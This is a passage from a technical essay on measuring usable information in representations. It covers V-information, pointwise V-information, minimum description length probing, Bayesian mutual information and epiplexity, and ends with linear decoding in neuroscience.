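Because of this asymmetry, the total uncertainty about several variables can depend on the order in which one adds it up. Under Shannon's definition, the order makes no difference. The pair has 2 bits of entropy and leaves no uncertainty about Y, while Y has 1 bit and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the pair, so the total is 2 bits either way. For the log-linear reader, starting with the pair gives 2 + 1 = 3 bits, while starting with Y gives 1 + 1 = 2. Xu and colleagues list this loss of additivity as a limitation, and suggest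 that additivity might hold for mathematically simple families, such as all functions computable in polynomial time.

### Estimating V-information from examples

An experimenter has N examples, not the true distribution. The natural estimate Î_V comes from finding the readout in V that fits the examples best with the representation, finding the one that fits best without it, and subtracting their average surprises. Xu and colleagues prove that if the log-probabilities always lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

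|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4ℜ_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

The second term depends only on the amount of data and the size of B. The first contains the Rademacher complexity, ℜ_N, which measures how closely the family can fit random noise on N examples. This complexity typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N but is larger for more flexible families.

To see why flexibility matters, suppose that each representation is a string of 100 random bits and that the label is an unrelated coin toss. The true V-information is zero for every family. In a sample of 1,000 examples, the strings will almost certainly all be different. If V contains every function, it includes a lookup table with the right answer for every example, so the estimate is about 1 bit. A log-linear readout has only 101 adjustable numbers, so its estimate would typically be below 0.1 bits.

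The guarantee is loose in practice. For linear readouts of vectors with length at most 1, predicting outputs of length at most 1, the bound at 10,000 examples and 95% confidence is roughly 0.4 nats, while the V-information itself can't exceed 0.5. Researchers therefore usually estimate the conditional entropy on held-out examples.

Mutual information is even harder to estimate from samples. Xu and colleagues discuss two popular estimators that train a neural network. The first, CPC, can't return more than log₂ N bits from a batch of N examples, so its estimate from a batch of 128 can't exceed 7 bits. The variance of the second, NWJ, grows exponentially with the mutual information. At 10 nats, the variance is at least 22,000 divided by the number of samples.

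The theorem covers only sampling error. It assumes that the experimenter has found the best readout in V for the sample, which is reasonable for linear regression but doubtful for large networks. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) warn in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that training a language model isn't guaranteed to find this readout, so anyone who uses one as the reader is assuming that it did.

A trained probe's cross-entropy is therefore a sum of three parts. The first is Shannon's H(Y | X), the uncertainty that no readout could remove. The second is the uncertainty added by restricting the reader to a family of readouts, H_V(Y | X) − H(Y | X), which *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls the V-entropy gap. The third is the difference between the trained probe's cross-entropy and that of the best readout in its family. For log-linear readouts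 of (a, b), the first part is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit.

*From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026), a study of communication between AI systems, gives a different remedy for each of three kinds of loss. If information is missing, the remedy is a better representation or a better link. If the family of readouts is too limited, the remedy is a richer family. If the family is adequate but the readout is poor, the remedy is better training. A single score gives only the total loss, so it doesn't show which remedy to try.

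V-information also describes what a reader could do. Suppose two readers have the representation (a, b, ab) and the same log-linear family, but one uses the right weights and the other leaves them all at zero. The first is always right and the second is right half the time, yet the V-information is 1 bit for both. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, an essay on Hume and causal learning, Wu (2026) draws a related distinction between having the right probabilities and being able to use them.

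### Finding structure and hiding attributes

Xu and colleagues first applied the measure to the Chow–Liu algorithm, which summarises the relations among many variables by linking them in a tree. The original algorithm chooses the tree with the greatest total mutual information across its links. They substituted V-information and, because it is directional, searched for the best directed tree. They simulated between 7 and 20 variables, each a vector of ten numbers, and compared the resulting trees with those from neural estimators of mutual information. V-information gave much more accurate trees at every sample size, although its readout families didn't match the distributions that generated the data. In one simulation, about 100 samples were enough to recover the true tree.

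They also used V-information to try to put the 20 frames of a video in order. Each video showed two moving handwritten digits, and the reader was a neural network that predicts images. When the digits moved with some randomness, the method recovered the order perfectly. When the motion was deterministic, every pair of frames had the same Shannon mutual information, so that measure could not be used to recover the order. V-information still fell as frames grew further apart, because distant frames are harder to predict, and the method could order frames less than nine steps apart.

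A third experiment concerned fairness. To keep a decision system from using a sensitive attribute, such as gender, developers often train its representation against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict the attribute. Xu and colleagues show that this minimises V-information for the adversary's family but may not protect against other families. They trained representations of three standard datasets against one family at a time and tested them against others. Each defence tended to work against the family used in training and fail against the rest. In one case, a small neural network predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.857 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from a representation trained against a different kind of readout. The coin example shows how this can happen. If the sensitive attribute is a XOR b, a log-linear adversary extracts no information about it from (a, b),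 but a network with one hidden layer can recover it completely.

### Training a representation for a known reader

If the reader is known in advance, V-information can be a training target. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem as a game. Alice announces a classification task and a family of readouts. Bob trains an encoder, a network that turns inputs into representations. Alice then picks any readout from her family that fits the training examples as well as possible, and Bob wants that readout to do well on new examples.

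The information bottleneck, an older method, has Bob keep as much mutual information with the label and as little with the input as he can. Dubois and colleagues object that mutual information doesn't distinguish a tangled representation from one that a linear classifier can separate. Bob could meet the older method's criterion by sending (a, b), even if Alice can use only log-linear readouts.

Dubois and colleagues replace both halves of the method. Bob should maximise the V-information about the label, so that Alice's family V contains a good readout. He should also remove anything that would let her readouts distinguish two examples with the same label. To do this, he assigns arbitrary labels to the examples within each class, trains extra readouts from V to predict them, and adjusts the encoder until those readouts fail. If no readout in V can distinguish one picture of a cat from another,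 Alice can't memorise the training cats, and any readout that classifies them correctly will also classify new cats correctly. Dubois and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, every best-fitting readout achieves the best possible test performance.

They tested the first half by training an image network for readouts of one width, then reading its frozen vectors with readouts of the same or a different width. Readouts performed best when the network had been trained for their own width and worst when it had been trained for much wider ones, because it then left the classes in arrangements that the narrower readouts couldn't separate.

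For the second half, they also looked for the readout that fitted the training data but did worst on the test set. Its loss was 1.41 with their method, 1.90 with dropout (which switches off random units during training) and 10.23 with neither. When Bob removed whatever a larger family of readouts than Alice's could distinguish, the loss was 1.94. In theory this should work as well as their method, but the larger family makes the quantity harder to estimate. The comparison suits their theory because Bob and Alice train separately. In ordinary training, their method did slightly worse than dropout.

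### The difficulty of a single example

V-information is an average, so one can ask how much each example contributes. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define pointwise V-information as

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y),

where g is the best readout in V without the input and g′ is the best with it. The average over all examples is the V-information. Here x is usually a text and V is a language model with adjustable weights, so the method consists of training the model twice, once on the texts and once on empty strings, and comparing the probabilities it gives to the correct label.

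A single example can have a negative PVI even though the average can't. For example, if one case is mislabelled, the readout of (a, b, ab) with k = 5 gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.7%, compared with 50% for a reader who saw nothing, so the PVI is −6.2 bits. Very low values can therefore help find labelling errors. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences with judgements of their grammaticality, one of the lowest values (−3.5 bits) belongs to "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset labels ungrammatical, though Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that it may well be acceptable.

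The same calculation can show what a model relies on. In the SNLI dataset, a model reads two sentences and must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For contradictions, the average PVI for BERT was 1.31 bits with the full text and 1.22 bits with the words in random order, so word order made little difference. With the first sentence removed, the average was still 0.59 bits. Judging a contradiction should require both sentences, so the people who wrote the second sentences must have left accidental clues in them.

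In a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, the full text provided 0.724 bits of information about the label, and a list of 50 potentially offensive words provided 0.490 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues used conditional V-information, a version by Hewitt and colleagues (2021) that counts only what one input adds to another, and found that these words contributed 0.482 bits beyond the sentiment of the post.

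*Quality over Quantity* (2025) uses PVI to decide which examples to keep when shrinking a training set. Frey and Ethayarajh use it to compare two kinds of reader. They studied more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. GPT-5-mini selected listings, and a smaller language model learned to predict its selections from the text. After the release of ChatGPT, the usable information in the listings rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest rise possible. In a study with human participants, usable information changed little or not at all. These results show that a text can become more informative for one reader and not for another. The data are observational, so they don't show that sellers were deliberately writing for machines.

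### Whether the value belongs to the representation

The V-information in a fixed representation changes with the reader. One can object that it therefore describes the representation and the reader together, so it can't be what people mean by the information in a representation.

The usual reply is that a measurement can be relative to an instrument and still describe the thing measured. Table salt dissolves in water but hardly at all in oil, so its solubility depends on the solvent, yet its solubility in water is still a fact about salt. Similarly, "(a, b) holds 0 bits about Y for log-linear readouts" is true of that representation no matter who asks. Mutual information is also relative to a set of readouts, the set of all functions, which no actual reader has. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) goes further and calls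 the need to choose V "a crucial design freedom".

One study compared layers of image networks by how well one layer's vectors predict another's, using three families of linear maps. The first could only rotate or reflect the vectors, the second could also rescale them uniformly, and the third could apply any linear map and a shift. In all 12,459 comparisons, the layers looked more alike as the family grew. This is guaranteed because each family contains the one before it, but it means that whether two layers "represent the same thing" has no answer until someone specifies the family of maps.

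The reply does concede that which of two representations is more informative can depend on the reader. For example, a noisy copy of Y that is wrong 11% of the time holds about 0.5 bits for almost any reader. It is more informative than the pair (a, b) for log-linear readouts, for which the pair holds 0 bits, but less informative for a network with a hidden layer, for which the pair holds 1 bit. A claim that one layer is "more informative" than another is therefore incomplete without a reader, and an experimenter who chooses the reader after seeing the scores can sometimes choose which layer comes out ahead. The fairness experiments show the practical risk of naming the wrong reader. Researchers also dispute which family should be the default and whether the network's own architecture should decide it.

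Whether V-information should be called "information" is a question about words. Pimentel and colleagues would take the cross-entropy of the best readout in V as a bound on mutual information, which a larger family might improve. Dubois and colleagues note that the formula for V-information is the same as a known lower bound, but they regard V-information as "the correct criterion rather than an estimate". The cross-entropy is the same on either view, and once researchers agree on V and the data, only evidence can settle its value.

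The definition also ignores how much computation a readout in V takes, and it excludes every readout outside V, however simple. A log-linear reader can add up a million coordinates but can't multiply two of them. It gets 0 bits from (a, b), although one multiplication would give it the answer, and practically 0 bits from a well-padded ciphertext, from which no feasible amount of computation would extract the answer.

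## Can the effort of extraction be measured?

An experimenter can allow complicated readouts and measure the effort they require. Researchers have measured this effort by the number of labelled examples needed, the length of the readout program, and computing time.

### Sending labels in as few bits as possible

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, counted the bits needed to send a set of labels from one person to another. Both people have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. If they also shared a trained probe that gives label y the probability p(y | r) for representation r, the sender could transmit each label in about −log₂ p(y | r) bits, so more probable labels would take fewer bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

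The online code conveys the probe without sending its weights:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, its random starting weights and a training procedure.
2. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with a code that treats all K possible labels as equally likely, which takes t₁ log₂ K bits.
3. Both train the probe on these labels. They follow the same procedure, so they end up with identical probes.
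4. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block of labels, and the receiver decodes it with the identical copy.
5. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far. They repeat steps 4 and 5 until the receiver has every label.

If the blocks end at t₁, t₂ and so on, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations).

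One measure of the effort of extraction is the description length of the labels given the representations, which is the number of bits needed to encode the labels using a probe's predictions as it learns. A probe that needs many examples predicts poorly for longer, so the labels take more bits to encode, even if the probe ends up as accurate as one that learned quickly.

Suppose 128 examples each have a label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Representation A gives each example one of 2 symbols, and representation B gives it one of 16. Within each representation, the symbols are equally common, and each symbol always goes with the same label. The probe is a lookup table that predicts the recorded label for any symbol it has seen. For a new symbol, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so encoding the label takes 1 bit. After n examples, the chance that the next symbol is new is (1/2)ⁿ for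 A and (15/16)ⁿ for B, so the expected code lengths are as follows.

| Labels sent | Examples already seen | Bits with A | Bits with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.25 | 3.09 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.03 | 4.77 |
| 17–32 | 16 | 0.00 | 5.70 |
| 33–64 | 32 | 0.00 | 4.06 |
| 65–128 | 64 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| Total | | 4.28 | 22.65 |

After training on all 128 examples, both probes get more than 99.9% of new labels right. The mutual information is 1 bit per label in each case, and so is the V-information if V contains every lookup table. The description lengths differ because B's table has 16 entries to learn and A's has 2. If the sender transmitted the labels one at a time instead of in blocks, the totals would be almost exactly 16 bits for B and 2 bits for A, or one bit per entry.

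The sender could also transmit the table, in 16 bits or 2, and the labels would then need no more bits. This is a two-part code, which consists of a model followed by the data encoded using that model.

### What description length found in ELMo

Voita and Titov applied these codes to ELMo, an early language model with a layer of word embeddings (layer 0) and two layers that use context. They trained probes on about 950,000 words to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. They also used a control task, in which each word has a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary probes and the length of the online code in thousands of bits.

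| Layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags took 75% more bits to send. An embedding identifies the word, so a large probe can memorise each word's tag, but it needs many examples to do so.

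They checked the results with a variational code, a kind of two-part code whose length includes the description of the probe's weights. It specifies each weight only as precisely as the task requires and removes units the probe doesn't need. The probes for layer 1 began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Training cut these to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes mostly agreed, so needing few examples and needing only a small probe seem to reflect the same regularity in the data.

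Code length was also more stable than accuracy. If we assume that real tags should be easier to extract than random ones, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe designs for layer 0, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Changing the random seed was enough to reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but it did not change their order by code length.

The injectivity theorem implies that mutual information can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, but description length usually can. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random matrices. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy in layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192,000 bits to 294,000. Coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, was an exception among their seven tasks. Its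 variational code for layer 2 was slightly shorter with the random network (54,300 bits against 56,800).

### A reader with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, built the limit on data into the definition of information. Pimentel had argued a year earlier that probing should estimate mutual information. In the new framework, the reader starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible probes, and updates it on a dataset d of N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the amount by which the representation R then lowers the reader's average surprise about Y:

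H_θ(Y | d) = −E[log₂ p_θ(Y | d)],

I_θ(R → Y | d) = H_θ(Y | d) − H_θ(Y | R, d).

Here p_θ is the reader's prediction after the update, and E is the average over the true distribution.

The lookup tables fit this definition exactly if the reader starts by treating every table as equally likely. After 10 examples, the reader can expect to extract 0.999 bits per label from A but only 0.48 from B. After 100 examples, the reader can expect to extract 0.998 bits per label from B.

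Bayesian mutual information also doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Replacing each of B's 16 symbols with whichever of A's 2 symbols has the same label raises the information after 10 examples from 0.48 bits to almost 1. With V-information, processing helped because the reader couldn't perform some operation, such as multiplication. Here it helps because the reader can use any lookup table but doesn't yet know which is right. Pimentel and Cotterell's proof uses a count whose average the reader doesn't know. The label depends on how far the count is from its average, so subtracting the average helps this reader, even though the subtraction is reversible and leaves the mutual information unchanged.

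Bayesian mutual information can also be negative. Suppose two coin tosses are unrelated, but the reader's prior gives them a 2/3 probability of matching. Seeing one toss then raises the reader's average surprise about the other from 1 bit to 1.085, so the information is −0.085 bits. More data would correct the mistake. Under technical conditions, Bayesian mutual information converges to mutual information as the data grow, provided the prior allows for the true distribution. If it doesn't, the limit is the V-information for the family of readouts that the prior allows.

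Pimentel and Cotterell measured how this information changed with dataset size in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using 50 sizes from a single example to the whole collection. They approximated the Bayesian update by training one probe with a penalty on large weights. On English dependency labels, vectors from BERT and similar models carried negative information when examples were scarce, because the probe overfitted. The smaller fastText vectors were already useful at that point. Random word vectors gradually approached fastText in English. The theory predicts this, because both kinds of vector identify the word and so have the same mutual information with the label.

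One objection to description length is that it grows without limit as the dataset grows, whereas Bayesian mutual information converges to a finite value. The objection holds whenever some uncertainty about the labels remains. A variant called surplus description length subtracts that uncertainty, but it may still grow without limit because a probe with continuous weights can keep refining them forever. This growth matters little when an experimenter compares two representations on the same dataset.

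The measures also come from the same learning curve. If the sender transmits labels one at a time, each adds H_θ(Y | R, d) to the code length, where d contains the labels already sent. The code length is the sum of these terms, while Bayesian mutual information uses the term at a single point. Pimentel and Cotterell hold that ease of extraction should describe the complexity of the task and not of the probe, but the disagreement is mainly about how to describe the curve. Curves for different representations can cross, as those for BERT and fastText did, so which representation is easier to read can depend on how many examples the reader has.

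### Entropy for an observer with limited time

Neither measure limits how long a readout takes to run. Cryptographers had been studying the effect of such limits since the 1980s. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. If a 128-bit seed produces a million bits, the string has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy, but someone with limited time and no seed can't predict it noticeably better than they could predict a million coin tosses.

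In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace their measure to this work. They credit Yao (1982) with an equivalent description of pseudorandomness, in which no efficient predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. In the computational version of entropy named after Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby (1999), a source counts as having high entropy if no efficient test can distinguish it from a source that really does. Another version, named after Yao, measures how far an efficient program can compress the source and still recover it.

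All of these measure how unpredictable data are. They don't measure how much there is to learn from data, which could be very little for a file of random noise and a great deal for a library. Finzi and colleagues separate the two with a two-part code. Let X be a random string of n bits, typically a whole dataset. They admit any program P that, within T(n) steps, can both calculate the probability it gives to a string and draw samples from the same distribution. Among these, P* is the program with the shortest expected total,

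|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. Its two parts are the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

A string of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every string the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. The conditional version, S_T(Y | R), is for a program that predicts labels Y from representations R. With 128 labels and representation B, storing the 16-entry table takes 16 bits (plus a fixed overhead) and removes 128 bits of uncertainty. With only 8 labels, sending the labels directly would take fewer bits than storing the table. Epiplexity therefore typically grows with the dataset, because more of the structure saves more bits than it takes to describe.

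The definition resembles *sophistication*, a measure from the 1980s that gives the length of the structural part of a string's shortest description. Finzi and colleagues show that adding a time limit to sophistication makes it useless, because a short interpreter with a built-in time-out could serve as the "structure" of every string. Looking for the shortest fast program that outputs a given string wouldn't be enough either, because a pseudorandom string has a short one, consisting of the generator and the seed. A program that models a distribution has to assign its probabilities before anyone draws the string, so it can't contain the seed.

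### What the theorems guarantee

Let G be a generator that turns a random k-bit seed into n bits, and let ε be the largest advantage with which any polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a constant c,

n − 2 − nε < H_Poly(G) ≤ n + c and S_Poly(G) ≤ c + nε,

where "Poly" means any polynomial time limit. Since ε is negligible, the output looks almost completely random and has almost no learnable structure.

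To see why, suppose an efficient program encodes a string in at least t fewer bits than its length n, by giving it a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ of the 2ⁿ strings can have a probability that high, and a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. Checking whether a string is one of them is itself an efficient test, so the generator's output passes it with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Adding this up for every t from 1 to n shows that the average saving is at most 1 + nε bits, so the entropy is at least n − 1 − nε bits. The uniform distribution achieves a total of n + c bits for program and entropy together, and the best program's total can't be larger, so at most c + 1 + nε bits remain for the program.

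The theorem about high epiplexity is much weaker. If one-way functions exist, some sequence of random variables has epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. The proof uses a family of distributions, each with its own secret key. A program that stores the key can model its distribution well. A program without the key can do so for only a tiny share of the keys, because otherwise it would break the encryption. There are too few very short programs to cover all the keys, so at least one key needs a longer program. The proof doesn't identify that key. The bound also grows slowly, since log₂ n is only about 20 for a string of a million bits. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is far below the growth they estimate for natural data, so the case for large amounts of epiplexity in text or images is empirical.

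### Estimating epiplexity from training runs

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. The space needed to store every weight would greatly overstate how much a network has learned, especially if the network is large and has seen little data. The researchers instead use two ways of encoding the training process that produced the weights.

Prequential coding uses the online code again. The estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss:

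|P| ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)],

where Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on example Zᵢ, and P_M is the final network. In the lookup-table example, the loss on B starts at 1 bit and falls to 0, and the area is 16 bits. For pure noise the loss never falls, and for a simple pattern it falls at once, so both give a small area. The method needs only an ordinary loss curve but is not rigorous, because the difference between two upper bounds is not itself an upper bound, and the argument doesn't guarantee a program that runs within the time limit.

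Requential coding trains a student network on examples drawn from a teacher network. The receiver has a copy of the student, so identifying each example takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. Adding up these bits over training gives the length of the student's code. Random details of the examples add nothing to this length as long as the student predicts them as well as the teacher does. The method gives an explicit program with a known running time, but it takes 2 to 10 times as long as prequential estimation, which typically gives estimates several times larger. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly, but this isn't guaranteed.

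*Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method naturally provides a signal that takes little compute on each batch of data and could train a network directly.

### Three apparent paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to explain three conflicts between classical information theory and machine learning. One is that a deterministic process can't add Shannon information, yet AlphaZero acquired a great deal of knowledge about chess from a few simple rules by playing against itself. The pseudorandom generator increases time-bounded entropy, turning k bits into nearly n. To show that structure can increase too, the team trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to a fixed rule about each cell and its neighbours. Each row had 64 cells and ran for 48 steps, and each dataset contained 100 million tokens. The three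 rules are almost equally short to write down, but their results differed. Rule 15 produced little entropy or epiplexity because its patterns are periodic. Rule 30 produced maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produced moderate entropy and high epiplexity, and its loss continued to fall slowly as the models trained.

The order of the data can also matter to a bounded observer. Let f be a one-way permutation, a one-to-one mapping of n-bit strings that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Predicting x and then f(x) leaves about n bits of time-bounded entropy. Predicting f(x) and then x leaves more, by an amount that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n as n grows. Xu and colleagues suggested that order might not matter for readouts that run in polynomial time, but it does if those readouts must be able to produce an answer, as Finzi and colleagues require. A readout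 that only had to give the probability of a proposed x could compute f(x) and return 1 if it matched the given value and 0 otherwise.

Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either with the moves before the final board or with the board first. Putting the board first raised entropy and, with enough computation, epiplexity, presumably because the model has to infer how the position arose. After further training, both models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first model was more accurate at judging which side was ahead. This fits the idea that more learned structure transfers better, but it is only one comparison. Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task.

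The third conflict concerns the belief that a model trained to predict data can learn no more than the process that generated them. A crime novelist can choose the murderer first, but a reader trying to predict the name has to infer it from the clues. In one test, a model received a row of 32 cells with h of them hidden and had to predict the row after four steps of Rule 30. Its loss approached h bits, the lowest possible, but the computation needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model checked all 2ʰ possibilities. Epiplexity rose as more cells were hidden, even though hiding cells hardly complicates the process that generates the data.

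More computation doesn't always reveal more structure. On Rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly learned more elaborate patterns as their compute budget grew. Past a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because the model had learned the simple rule itself.

Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images, using models with up to 160 million parameters and a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The images contained the most total information but the least epiplexity, and over 99% of their information counted as random. Text had the most epiplexity. That could help explain why training on text transfers so widely, but the datasets differ in many other ways. Scaling laws describe how loss falls with more data and larger networks. In a simplified model based on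 these laws, the epiplexity of a dataset of D tokens approaches a limit proportional to D¹⁻ᵝ as computation grows. With β = 0.28, a typical value, doubling the dataset raises this limit by only about 65%.

### How epiplexity differs from V-information

V-information requires a target, Y, whereas epiplexity requires only a dataset and a time limit. Epiplexity measures the length of the best model of the dataset under that limit. Since it doesn't involve a target, we can't use the epiplexity of a collection of text to tell whether parts of speech are easy to extract from it.

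Conditional epiplexity is defined for a specific target, but it measures the size of the readout, not its success. In the lookup-table example, the V-information is 1 bit per label for both representations, while the conditional epiplexity is about 2 bits for A and 16 for B, plus overhead. Conditional epiplexity is low when a representation contains a plain copy of Y, because a very short program can read it. It is also low when the representation is a well-padded ciphertext, because no feasible program can recover Y and the best one is a very short program that guesses. Only the time-bounded entropy distinguishes these cases, because it is near zero for the copy and near its maximum for the ciphertext.

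The meaning of "epiplexity" is not yet settled. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the word both for the mutual information between an agent's state and a named feature of its environment and for the description-length measure, which it reports when that feature isn't accessible.

Finzi and colleagues claim a further advantage over V-information, whose limits apply to using a readout but not to finding it. Their estimates count training time because the program they encode is a training run. But the limit in the formal definition applies only to running P*, so a program could store the result of a very long search and only its extra length would count. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) accordingly describes epiplexity as a static quantity that measures how much structure is available in principle, but not what is required to learn it. The paper presents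 its own account of those requirements as a complement, not a rebuttal.

### What the reader still has to bring

Each of these measures depends on choices that the data don't settle. Voita and Titov had to choose a type of probe and a sequence of block sizes. Finzi and colleagues used particular network designs and training methods, and a better design might yield a shorter code. Even the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages usually changes the length by no more than a constant, but that constant can easily exceed the 20 or so bits in the theorem about high epiplexity.

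Prior knowledge can reverse a ranking. If the sender and receiver already knew the 16-entry table for B, sending its labels would require no bits, while A would still require about 2 bits even with the labels sent one at a time. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related point about simulated markets. A learner who sees only the simulated prices may have much to discover, but the epiplexity can fall sharply once the learner has the simulator's code. Pimentel and Cotterell make such knowledge explicit as a prior, but someone still has to choose that prior. For their probes, they chose one that started with no preference among the labels.

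The time limit is also a choice. The theorems allow any polynomial running time, including programs far too slow for any real computer, whereas the experiments fix the number of operations. On Rule 54, changing that number was enough to turn a dataset with a lot of structure into one that a short program could explain.

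## Why should a linear readout be the standard?

With V-information, the experimenter chooses the readout family, and the usual choice is linear. Some neuroscientists call a representation of a property explicit only if a linear readout can extract that property. This definition is a choice of terminology, but the usual reasons for it are factual claims. One is that a neuron, or a unit in an artificial network, is itself roughly a linear readout of its inputs. Another is that brains and networks put information into a linearly readable form before they use it.

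### Untangling in the visual system

DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, asked why recognising objects is hard when the eye usually supplies enough information to do it. About 1 million ganglion cells carry signals from the retina to the brain, so each glimpse corresponds to a point in a space of about 1 million dimensions, one for each cell's firing rate. When a face turns, moves or changes size, the point moves. All the points that one face can produce form a curved surface, which DiCarlo and Cox call the object's manifold.

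The manifolds of two people's faces don't normally cross, so the retina's activity determines which face is present. But the manifolds are like sheets of paper crumpled together, and a linear readout with a threshold can't separate them because it can draw only flat boundaries. DiCarlo and Cox describe the information in the retina as "badly formatted" rather than missing.

In their account, the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas from the primary visual cortex (V1) to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), untangles the manifolds. In recordings from about 200 IT neurons in monkeys, linear classifiers could accurately identify an object's category within 300 milliseconds of its appearance, despite changes in its position and size. Non-linear classifiers did little better. The same classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size, so the success with IT can't be due to the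 classifiers alone. The comparison is a little unfair to V1, because V1 has far more neurons than IT, so 200 cells are a smaller share of it.

DiCarlo and Cox chose linear readouts because a single neuron can implement one by adding up its weighted inputs and firing if the total passes a threshold. They accept that one could also describe recognition as a single, very complicated function of the retinal image, and they call the difference "largely terminology". They prefer to describe recognition in stages because this fits what is known about the visual stream.

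The brain can untangle face manifolds without discarding information. DiCarlo and Cox suggest that the visual stream flattens the manifolds and lines them up, so that one linear readout can extract identity and another can extract pose from the same IT neurons. If every IT neuron responded to identity alone, each face's manifold would shrink to a point, and nobody could tell from IT which way the face was pointing.

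### What an experimenter can decode

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) attack what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. By "represents", they mean that the pattern carries the information and has a function in the brain because it carries that information.

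Researchers who rely on the dictum already distrust powerful non-linear classifiers, which might extract information that no part of the brain could. They treat a linear classifier as a safe substitute for a downstream neuron. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy". A classifier will use any difference between two experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses it too.

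Their main examples come from functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Most neurons in an area called V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Yet in one study, a linear classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Later research found that V1 has a bias in how it responds to different directions that V5/MT+ lacks, which seems to explain the difference. A failure to decode information can also mislead. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that certain face-selective areas strongly represent the identity of a face, but classifiers could not decode identity from MRI data.

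Part of this objection applies only to voxels. A voxel averages over many neurons, and no neuron receives voxels as inputs, so a linear readout of voxels doesn't model anything the brain does. A linear readout of recorded neurons is at least a computation that another neuron could perform. In an artificial network, the experimenter can also record every activation exactly. But the rest of the objection still applies, because showing that a neuron could use certain weights doesn't show that any neuron does.

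A simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. Decoding can succeed whenever two codes map systematically onto each other, even if the system uses only one of them. For instance, the last binary digit of a number depends only on whether its last decimal digit is odd.

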